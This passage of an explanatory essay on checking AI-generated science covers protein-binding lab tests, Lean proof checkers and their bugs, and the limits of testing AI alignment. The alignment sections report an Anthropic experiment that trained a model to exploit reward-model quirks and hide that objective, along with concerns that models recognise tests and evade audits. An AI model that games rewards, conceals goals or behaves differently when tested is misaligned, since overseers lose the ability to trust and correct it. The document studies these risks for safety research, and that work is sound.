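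The formula also shows why measuring at one concentration isn't enough. A solution with more protein bends light differently, so the signal can jump even if nothing attaches. That false signal grows in proportion to the concentration, while real binding levels off as the sites fill up. With a K_D of 100 nanomolar, raising the concentration from 100 to 1,000 nanomolar increases the real signal only 1.8 times, while the false signal grows tenfold. With a K_D of 5,000 nanomolar, the real signal would grow 8.5 times over the same range, which is much harder to tell from the false signal, so apparent weak binders are the most likely to be mistakes.

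Shanehsazzadeh counted one design, meant to bind a Nipah virus protein, as a failure even though it passed Twist's automatic quality check as a weak binder. The signal rose and fell abruptly, grew in proportion to the concentration, and also appeared with an unrelated protein. Adaptyv saw no response. A pipeline that used only the fitted K_D would have recorded the design as a binder.

The two laboratories reached the same verdict on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. Because most designs failed, random labelling at the same rates would have produced about 62% agreement. Disagreement on the other 11% is large enough to matter when only a quarter of designs succeed. Some of it arose because the laboratories made the proteins differently. Adaptyv used a cell-free process and Twist used human cells, and Twist found that a few designs Adaptyv could not produce did bind.

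Shanehsazzadeh wrote the rule for combining the two laboratories' results only after both had reported them. Fixing it in advance would have made the evidence stronger, but the rule changed little. Adaptyv alone had found 336 binders, and combining the results removed one and added 19.

### Confidence scores beside outcomes

Claude ranked its designs mostly by a confidence score from programs that predict how a designed protein and its target would fit together. The score rates the predicted contact between the two. After the campaigns, the team recalculated it in the same way for every tested design, averaging the results of three programs. The team reports median scores for several targets with very different outcomes.

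| Target | Median confidence score | Designs that bound | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEGF-A, a growth factor | 0.72 | 54 of 90 | 60% |
| Nipah virus protein G | 0.72 | 19 of 90 | 21% |
| BBF-14, an artificial protein | 0.68 to 0.70 | 3 of 90 | 3% |
| 15-PGDH, an enzyme | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1 of 30 | 3% |
| MBP, a bacterial protein | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0 of 90 | 0% |

The scores for VEGF-A and the Nipah protein were the same, but three times as many designs succeeded against VEGF-A. All 90 designs for MBP failed, although their scores were only slightly below those of the successful targets. A known binder tested on the same plate did attach to MBP, so the problem was with the designs, not the target. The scores alone would have given no reason to be especially suspicious of these 90 designs.

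Shanehsazzadeh calls the scores "calibrated with binding", but unlike forecasts, they are not probabilities. Higher-scoring designs for the same target still bound more often on twelve of the thirteen targets with enough data to judge. Across all fifteen targets, the correlation between median score and success rate was 0.61.

Claude's ranking was useful for the same reason. In the three main sets of campaigns, Claude produced 41 ranked lists, and the first design on the list bound in 20 of them (49%), compared with 28% of all designs. Without laboratory tests to catch the mistakes, a pipeline that accepted only Claude's first choice would have been wrong slightly more often than right. But testing just the first five designs on each list would have saved a lot of laboratory work and still found at least one binder in 27 lists, compared with 36 when the laboratories tested all thirty.

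Filtering by score could also reject good designs. Scores were near zero for SpCas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, because the programs mostly failed to predict the structure of the enzyme with its guide RNA. Yet laboratory tests found proteins that bound to it, all of which a strict cut-off on the recalculated score would have discarded. Nobody would have noticed the mistake, because rejected designs aren't tested in a laboratory.

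Adding more prediction programs helped only a little. The team had tested the three programs on an older public set of 3,532 designs. They used average precision, which measures how well a score ranks binders above non-binders and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The best single program reached 0.62 and the three together 0.66. Two of the three are versions of the same program, so a small gain is unsurprising. On Claude's designs, seven other programs combined did slightly better than the original three (0.57 compared with 0.52). This comparison favours the seven, because Claude had already used the other three to select the designs, which left less variation in their scores.

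That selection is also a reason to distrust high scores. Claude repeatedly altered its best candidates and kept the ones that scored higher. Some of these changes make a protein bind better, while others raise the score only because of an error in the prediction program, and the score doesn't show which is which. The AI Scientist had a similar problem when it chose methods by their test scores.

### Faults in robots and instruments

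Automated laboratories also break down. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes nights at the A-Lab when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The work stops, and the robots cannot always restart it. A graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed and tries to fix the problem using the laboratory's cameras. In the A-Lab's early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could press its start button.

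These faults delay the work but do little harm to the results, because everyone can see that the experiment stopped. A fault that leaves the equipment running and producing numbers, as OPERA's loose cable did, is more dangerous. Anthropic's project had such a fault with a protein called mature GDF-8, which clumped together and stuck to the sensors whether or not a design had captured it. This happened at both laboratories, so comparing their results could not have corrected it. The team discarded the results for all 120 designs. Software that treated any strong signal as binding might have counted many of them as successes.

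Without a working control, a laboratory that finds no binding cannot easily tell whether the designs failed or the target was inactive. Known binders confirmed that most of Adaptyv's targets were active, but the known binders for TrkA did not form properly, and one plate ran with no controls.

AI systems can also introduce faults when they plan experiments. Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds automated laboratories, let OpenAI's GPT-5 design experiments on making proteins without living cells. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, only two of the 480 plates the model designed had fundamental flaws, though one bad plate can spoil every reaction on it.

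When real successes are rare, even a low rate of false positives can produce a large share of the reported successes. Suppose Onava's test detected every true binder but also reported binding for 5% of the proteins that do not bind. About 15 of OpenAI's 35 successes would then be false, and the true success rate would be 6% instead of 11%. The 5% is hypothetical, and Onava's test may be much better. But a single positive result, such as the one for TrkA, deserves a second measurement before anyone builds on it. The news accounts mention no repeat by another laboratory.

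### From a binder to a drug

A protein that binds its target is still far from a working drug, as Faisal (2026) warns in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*. Binding is a surrogate endpoint, like the count of extra heartbeats in the CAST trial, though it is nearly always necessary for this kind of drug. oaoage notes that tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later.

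A good binder can fail any of those tests. The protein might also attach to other molecules in the body, fall apart in the blood, or attach to a part of the target that does not affect the disease. Claude aimed most of its designs at the surfaces that natural partners use, which makes an effect more likely. But Shanehsazzadeh did not determine the structure of any design attached to its target, so where each one binds remains a prediction. A design can pass the laboratory test even if the model was wrong about how it would attach.

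Researchers usually test a drug in animals first, which adds another difficulty because an animal's version of the target may differ from the human one. Of 233 binders that the laboratories tested against the mouse version of their target, 130 also bound it. A test in ordinary mice would show little about whether the other 103 work as drugs, because these proteins would have nothing to attach to.

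### Why the loop is harder to close in biology

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), written with Ada Fang and three others, Marinka Zitnik argues that this kind of difficulty is typical of AI for biomedicine. She contrasts biology with mathematics and program search, where software can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost. A system can therefore generate huge numbers of candidates, discard nearly all of them and still make progress. In biology, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, so the AI system has to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

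Suppose one idea in 10,000 is right. A reliable checker in mathematics can pick out the right one from all 10,000. A biological test that wrongly passes 1% of false ideas would return about 100 wrong ones along with it. A second test with the same error rate would leave about one wrong idea and the right one, provided its errors were unrelated to the first test's.

Negative results are also ambiguous. A programmer can usually rerun a failed test and trace the fault, but a designed protein may show no binding because its shape is wrong, because the protein did not form, or because the target was inactive. Adaptyv could not produce 61 of Claude's designs, and the team counted those as failures unless Twist found that they bound. This is reasonable for calculating a success rate, but a model trained only on the labels could learn to classify shapes as bad when the problem was in production.

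Zitnik accepts that several AI systems have produced findings that laboratories confirmed, but describes the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal". The cases from 2026 fit that description. OpenAI and Anthropic tested hundreds of designs, but in the tests reported here they sent each design to the laboratory once, and the models did not use the results to design a better batch. Eve does revise its ideas after each experiment, but the university's article gives no example of an experiment overturning one.

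Automation is the obvious reply to this argument, because robots can make biological tests much faster and cheaper. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 did get results back and use them over several rounds. Scientific American reports that the project tested more than 36,000 different reactions and achieved a production cost 40% below a published benchmark. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million cell experiments a week, so tests are no longer scarce in some parts of biology.

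But the Ginkgo project had an unusually convenient goal. The team wanted to reduce the cost of making protein, and they could calculate it from the price of the ingredients and the amount of protein in a reaction, which is easy to measure. In drug discovery, the tests that robots can run millions of times are surrogates, such as pictures of cells, and running them faster does not make them better at predicting whether a patient will recover. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, says that 90% of attempts in his field fail. He thinks the field can either run far more experiments at the same failure rate or build more precise models of disease so that fewer fail, and his institute has chosen the second.

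Zitnik proposes that scientists choose which experiments to run, while AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses against incoming results and maintains a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. This record would make failures as easy to count as successes, if people cannot remove the hypotheses that did badly. People would still have to decide how to ration the scarce experiments. Any fault in the measurements would also carry into the record, so a false signal like the one for the Nipah protein could be entered as a confirmed hypothesis and shape the next round of ideas.

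## Fields without a direct laboratory test: mathematics and AI safety

Biological tests are slow and noisy, but a laboratory can make a protein and see whether it binds. Mathematicians cannot test a theorem this way because most theorems cover infinitely many cases, though they can use software to check every step of a proof. AI safety researchers can experiment on existing models, but they cannot safely give a powerful system a real chance to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does.

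### A proof that experts announced too early

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing one after another gives a transformation also in the collection, and every transformation can be undone. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same are an example. Finite groups break down into simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers factor into primes. The classification of finite simple groups states that each belongs to one of a few known infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, spread over more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

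In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced that the classification was complete. But the proof for one class, the quasithin groups, depended on a long manuscript that its author had never finished. Mathematicians closed the gap only in 2004, with a 1,221-page proof, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). Hardly anyone could have checked the whole proof alone. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker therefore treat trust and consensus as part of the theorem's history.

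On 26 October 2026 Axiom Math, an AI company, released the first complete computer-checked version. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Lean is a language for stating and proving theorems precisely enough for a computer to check. The work exposed many errors in the published papers. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more significant.

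The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. An involution is an element that changes nothing when applied twice, like a half-turn of the cube, and its centralizer consists of the elements that give the same result whether they come before or after it. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes O(G) for the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements (a normal subgroup is a smaller group by which the larger one can be divided). A group G is unbalanced if it has an involution t for which

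O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G)

where C(t) is the centralizer of t. The theorem classifies the groups with this property.

John Walter's 1986 proof relied on an assertion that turned out to be false. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) gives a counterexample, PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. Axiom then worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, on a new result that filled the gap in the proof. The theorem was true, but for forty years experts had mistakenly thought they had a proof of it.

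Small error rates matter in a proof of this size. A separate team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing had formalised four major theorems of the classification by August 2026. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the network of results leading to the last of these theorems contains 30,298 statements, and that its longest chain of dependence has 458 levels. If each level had an independent 99.9% chance of being sound, the whole chain would have a 63% chance of being sound. Even at 99.99% per statement, the chance that all 30,298 are sound is only about 5%. The classification survived because mathematicians can usually repair a flawed step once someone finds it.

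### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The formal proof of Hales's own theorem on packing spheres took about 20 work-years. AI agents now do most of the work of writing formal proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its agents had written in 11 days.

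In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each proof. One rule of logic, for example, allows a proof to go from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". The kernel accepts B only if the two occurrences of A match, however reasonable the step looks. Checking a whole proof takes a very large number of such comparisons, starting from axioms or from results that the kernel has already accepted. Authors can leave a gap, but they have to mark it with a special keyword or declare an extra axiom, and anyone can search the code for both. Such a search would have shown at once that a manuscript like the one on quasithin groups was unfinished.

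The verdict therefore does not depend on what anyone believes about groups. AI agents trained on the 1986 paper might all accept Walter's false assertion, and a panel of AI reviewers might approve it unanimously. But to use it in Lean, they would have to prove it, and a false assertion has no valid proof. Repeated attempts also do not make a wrong result more likely to pass, as they would in a noisy biological test.

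### When the checker has a bug

Proof checkers, like other programs, have faults. The Collatz conjecture says that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, and tripling it and adding one if it is odd, always leads to 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted. A version of nanoda, a second checker written by a different programmer in a different language, also accepted it.

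de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how it passed. Lean's kernel failed to check certain terms inside complicated definitions. Nanoda did check those terms, but had an unrelated fault that let through a wrong name elsewhere, which its developer had fixed a week before the kernel bug was reported. The proof put a term that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the one place where Lean's kernel did not look.

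The two checkers had different mistakes, and a single input exploited both, whereas Knight and Leveson's students had made the same mistakes on the same inputs. Using two checkers with independent errors protects well against accidents, because an ordinary proof is very unlikely to run into two unrelated faults at the same point. It protects less well against a system that searches for anything both will accept. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the design.

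In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof software for decades, is sceptical that second checkers are worthwhile. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main checker missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI security model had found several more faults in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence for a second checker, but it comes from a deliberate search for bugs and does not show how often false proofs arise in ordinary use.

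Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that the official kernel checked this proof, so some circularity remains, and that a compiler fault could still affect the result. To guard against such faults, the developers also translated the checker into another programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians turned to con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Joachim Breitner, who created the checker, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

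### What people still have to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. It cannot confirm that the statement means what its authors intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

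In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. This mistake would do little damage, because nobody could prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a definition accidentally describes objects that cannot exist, any claim about all such objects is true, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it.

Someone therefore has to read the statement and every definition behind it. For the classification, Buzzard estimates that the crucial definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, take up about 5,600 lines. That is roughly one in every 7,700 lines of the project, so the checker has made an impossible reading task manageable. But as of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement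 is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

That evidence rules out some mistakes better than others. Suppose the formal statement claims only that every finite simple group is on the list. An error in a definition that removed a real group from the list would make the statement false, so it could not be proved. But if a definition were too broad, the list would include things that don't belong, and the statement would still be provable, perhaps more easily. People who check the 5,600 lines should therefore look hardest for definitions that are too broad.

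A paper can also come with Lean code that proves less than its main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which had some Lean code. Among 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counts around 38 for which the code does not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that code was attached could easily assume that it proved the main result.

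A formal proof also doesn't have to follow the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two arguments do not correspond. They also proved that no algorithm can always translate ambiguous mathematical prose faithfully, though people can still check a particular translation. Asher (2026) did so in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, using two AI agents to help. One compared the papers with the code, and the other challenged the first agent's findings. The Lean code stated the final theorem correctly, but several intermediate results differed from those in the papers. These differences don't matter for knowing whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who plans to reuse a step from the written proof has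 to take them into account.

### The test that nobody can run

Researchers can also formally prove properties of software, but the proofs hold only under their stated assumptions. For example, a proof that an AI system is safe if it pursues a certain goal does not show that the system pursues that goal. Whether it does is a question for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend.

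Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), explain why it is hard to test whether an AI system is safe. Researchers cannot safely give an advanced system the chance to do serious harm and watch whether it does, so they have to measure something else, such as honesty, and infer from that how it would behave. Honesty is a surrogate endpoint, like the count of irregular heartbeats before CAST, but cardiologists could eventually check theirs with a trial that counted deaths. A misaligned system might behave well in every test because it can tell that it is being tested, or because it has not yet met the circumstances that would make it behave badly. Good behaviour so far is weak evidence against either possibility.

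AI developers nevertheless plan to hand over more and more alignment research to AI systems, partly because human researchers may be too slow to keep up with advances in AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concluded that there is "a real shot" at doing this safely, and that much depends on whether people can evaluate the work.

Carlsmith divides alignment research according to how people can check it. Empirical research can be checked by experiment. For example, if an AI system builds a monitor that is supposed to catch 95% of sabotage attempts, researchers can stage new attempts and count how many it catches. Carlsmith is similarly optimistic about work that people can check with formal methods such as proof checkers. Conceptual research cannot be checked in either way. A typical example is an argument that a training method will still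 work on systems far more capable than today's, which nobody can test because those systems do not exist yet. People have to judge the argument itself, and several AI reviewers may accept it because they all make the same mistake.

Carlsmith considers two ways to evaluate conceptual research done by AI systems. People can examine the output, with other AI systems helping to find its flaws. They can also examine the process that produced it, by studying how the system behaves and whether it reasons honestly and well on questions whose answers people already know. Researchers can study both methods experimentally. He therefore proposes automating a large amount of empirical research first and using it to learn how far people can trust AI systems with conceptual work.

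Experiments also need interpretation, which blurs the distinction. Deciding whether a test of honesty measures honesty, for example, is a conceptual judgment. Carlsmith accepts this. In a reply to readers on the forum version of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he compares much alignment research to biology, physics and computer science, where he thinks human evaluation has a decent track record, or at least a better one than in philosophy or futurism. The comparison is fair, but the track record in those fields is partly due to later measurements, such as CAST, that corrected mistaken experts. In alignment research, experts might discover a mistake only when it causes the catastrophe they were trying to prevent.

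Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Some of the tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic mistakes when judging them, so the errors they miss will tend to be in the same direction. People or AI systems could also combine correct results wrongly, for example by counting several studies that share an assumption as independent evidence. Carlsmith treats deliberate sabotage by the AI system doing the research as a further danger.

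Carlsmith agrees that evaluation is the main difficulty and wants to study it by experiment, so their argument does not refute his plan. The disagreement is mostly about how well lessons from checkable tasks will carry over to uncheckable ones. An AI system's good answers to conceptual questions that experts have settled are some evidence for trusting it on open questions. But experts were able to agree on the settled questions, and the open ones may be harder in the ways that mislead both people and models.

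### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can make part of the problem testable by creating a flaw themselves and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Other researchers have similarly planted errors in papers.

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. A team at Anthropic trained a language model on invented documents that described quirks in how reward models give scores, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The team then rewarded the language model for exploiting most of these quirks. Afterwards it also exploited quirks it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores, whether or not this helped the user. The team also trained it not to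 reveal this objective when asked.

Four other teams had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model, without being told the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. They questioned the model, searched the data and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

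The organisers could tell when a team had failed because they knew the answer. In an ordinary audit, a team that finds nothing cannot tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor. The result also suggests that access matters a great deal, as it did when reviewers of AI-written papers could see the logs and code. But only one team had limited access, and its members may have been less skilled or less lucky.

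Three successes in four attempts do not establish a reliable success rate. If the four attempts are treated as independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model with the same flaw, so the observed success rate mostly reflects differences between teams. Estimating how many kinds of hidden objective such audits can find would require testing many models with different flaws.

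### Flaws that nobody planted

Even a large set of planted flaws might not show whether auditors can find flaws that arise by accident. The hidden objective in Anthropic's game came from documents that described it in words, and auditors could find those documents by searching the training data. An objective that a model picked up by accident during training might leave no such trace, have no simple description, or appear only in situations that no auditor thought to try. People can plant only flaws that they can imagine, and auditors with similar training are likely to imagine them too.

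Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw. An audit then finds nothing. If the audit detects 75% of such flaws, the chance that the model has one falls to 0.1 × 0.25 / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9), or 2.7%. If it detects 75% of planted flaws but only 20% of natural ones, the chance of a natural flaw falls only to 8.2%. The game can estimate the detection rate for planted flaws but not for natural ones.

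Planted flaws are still useful for finding out which methods fail. If a method cannot find an objective that people deliberately trained into a model, even with the documents still in the training data, it deserves little trust on subtler objectives. Success is less informative, because a method that passes an easy test may still fail a harder one.

Anthropic appears to give this kind of evidence limited weight. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. The report cites four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how the company trained its current models, and its alignment assessment of them. Taken alone, the experience with adversarial processes supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

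Combining four moderate arguments into a strong one is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that recognises when it is being tested could produce misleading evidence for several of them at once. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may well find gaps in the argument, but its approval adds little to the evidence that Claude models are trustworthy.

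### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed these arguments in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

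Capabilities are easier to test than intentions. If a model keeps making mistakes when it tries to carry out a long, covert operation in a simulation, that is fairly direct evidence that it could not do so in reality. A model might deliberately hide what it can do, which is why Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Researchers can still stage the task and see how far the model gets, but they have no comparable way to observe what it would do if it could succeed.

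METR is separate from Anthropic, but its check was only partly independent. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. If Anthropic had measured something wrongly, the reviewers would have repeated the mistake, like the physicists who reanalysed OPERA's data with the same faulty timing. Anthropic could also veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing and METR did not change any of its conclusions. The internal report included examples missing from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

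METR had much more data for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which covered the risk that AI systems could accelerate AI research itself. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for such acceleration. Limited capability is therefore a temporary reason for confidence, and as models improve, the case for their safety will have to depend more on evidence about alignment, which METR had found inadequate.

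## Proposals for what to test, when and how much

Reviewers already have more claims to check than they can manage. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. In one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Some proposals for dealing with this shortage of reviewers would make existing studies easier to inspect, while others would pay for new measurements.

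### Complete records

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require full logs and code with every study that an AI system runs, because their auditor found far more faults when it had these records than when it had only the paper. People could not read all the logs, so AI auditors would do most of the auditing. Collecting the files at submission also avoids having to ask for them later. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code for 204 *Science* papers and could reproduce only 26% of them.

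The files take up storage, and companies may refuse to reveal how their systems work. *AI and the PI* raises the more basic objection that full transcripts are too long and rarely contain what a reader needs. It recommends a short account of the main assumptions, rejected approaches and remaining doubts. That would be easier to read, but it could leave out the same failed experiments as the research paper, so auditors need the log to check it. They also need a log that the AI system cannot alter. This is one attraction of running AI analyses on shared public computers that record every action, as *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure* (Baker, Cain and colleagues, 2026) proposes.

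Automated auditing also produces false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a test in which language models found nearly all the planted flaws in statistical scripts but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts.

Leading machine learning conferences ask for much less than Luo and colleagues propose. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to state whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments or interpreted results, among other tasks. ICLR 2027 encourages authors to submit code but does not require it, and reviewers need not look at it. NeurIPS 2026 also encourages code, and it requires a checklist that covers reproducibility. Authors must describe their use of AI agents only if that use is an important, original or non-standard part of the method. A reader of an ICLR paper may therefore learn that an AI system ran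 the experiments, but not how many it ran.

Disclosure rules also depend on honesty. When NeurIPS ran detection software on 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track, the software flagged every passage in 273 of them as containing AI-generated text. Such software makes mistakes, but the organisers found the number surprisingly high.

### Plans registered in advance

Researchers can limit selective reporting by publishing their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data. In a Registered Report, the journal also commits to publishing the study whatever the result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the gap but probably not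 all of it.

AI systems can follow the same procedure. *Closing the Empirical Loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote its plans as preregistration reports, tested 288 people online and produced three psychology papers. All three reported that the relationship being studied was absent or negligible. A system rewarded for finding improvements might have left out such results.

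Registration works less well when experiments are quick to run. A system that can finish a computer experiment in minutes could run it first and register the plan afterwards. It could also register a hundred plans for effects that do not exist and publish the five or so that succeed by chance. To prevent both, a registry would have to list every plan with its outcome, and someone other than the system would have to control access to the data. Two of the three studies by Wehr and colleagues reused the data from the first. When data are reused, readers need to know what the system had already seen when it wrote the plan.

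Exploratory research doesn't fit a fixed plan, because scientists often discover something they were not looking for. They can still register a separate test of the discovery on new data. This requires an extra experiment, so it makes most sense for findings that others will build on.

### Random audits

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) proposes that conferences choose some accepted papers at random and check them rigorously, for example by rerunning the code or validating a theorem. Random choice lets the organisers estimate the failure rate among all accepted papers, including those nobody suspected. But rerunning code is only a reproduction, so an audit has to repeat the experiment to catch bad data.

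If a share p of results is false, the chance that n random tests include at least one false result is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

This comes to 59 tests if 5% of results are false and 299 if 1% are. Both figures assume that the test always detects a false result. If it detects only some false results, p has to be the share of results that are both false and detectable.

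| Share of results that are false | Tests needed if the test reveals every error | Tests needed if it reveals half | Tests needed if it reveals none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | No number is enough |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | No number is enough |

The last column applies to an audit that would miss the same errors as the original study. For example, the A-Lab could have repeated its X-ray analysis on hundreds of samples without learning that some of the crystals it had identified as ordered were disordered.

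These numbers barely change whether a pipeline produces ten thousand results or a million, so the share of results that need testing falls as output grows. But an audit that finds a problem does not find every case of it. If 500 of 10,000 results are false, 59 tests would find about three. Three failures in 59 are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 14%, so the organisers would need more tests to learn how common false results are.

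You and colleagues expect even rare audits to deter weak papers, because a paper that fails would become a liability to its authors. But at an audit rate of 2%, 49 of every 50 weak papers escape audit, so the penalty would have to be at least 49 times the benefit of a publication to deter them. They also want audits to correct the record rather than punish, which would keep the penalty small. Rare audits are therefore easier to justify as a way to measure the failure rate than as a deterrent.

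### What two reviewers cannot estimate

One could estimate how many errors reviewers missed from how much their findings overlap, which would take fewer resources than running experiments. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count how many have marks.

Suppose two reviewers each find 40 errors in a set of papers, and 32 of the errors are the same. The second reviewer found 32 of the first one's 40, or 80%. If that reviewer finds 80% of all errors, the 40 they found must be 80% of the total, which is therefore 50:

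estimated total = (40 × 40) / 32 = 50

Together the reviewers found 48 different errors, so the estimate implies that only two remain. But if the papers also contain 50 errors that neither reviewer can detect, the three numbers in the formula don't change, and the estimate is still 50 errors when the true total is 100.

The method assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find an error the first missed as one the first caught. That assumption fails when the reviewers share a blind spot. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would give a more precise estimate of the errors they can find, but estimating the rest takes a different kind of test.

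### Choosing which claims to test

Random audits spend most of their tests on claims that matter little. Researchers can aim other tests at the claims where a mistake would do the most damage. Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, define the value of replicating a claim as the importance of being right about it multiplied by the chance of currently being wrong. A simple rule for a research pipeline replaces importance with the number of results that depend on the claim, and divides by cost:

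priority = doubt × number of dependent results / cost of testing

Suppose claim A has a 50% chance of being wrong, supports 4 other results and costs $1,000 to test. Claim B has a 10% chance of being wrong, supports 200 results and costs $5,000 to test.

| | Doubt | Dependent results | Cost | Priority per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 0.5 | 4 | $1,000 | 2 |
| Claim B | 0.1 | 200 | $5,000 | 4 |

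The priority is the expected number of results that the pipeline will find to be based on a false claim per $1,000 it spends. Claim B comes first, although it is more likely to be true and costs five times as much to test.

Isager and colleagues use citations per year to estimate a claim's importance and sample size to estimate how uncertain it is, and they warn that both measures are imperfect. Scientists cite papers out of habit or to please colleagues, and citation counts miss much of a claim's effect on medical practice. An automated pipeline could do better by recording which results depend on which claims. It should also estimate how many future results will depend on a claim, since a test cannot improve decisions that people have already made.

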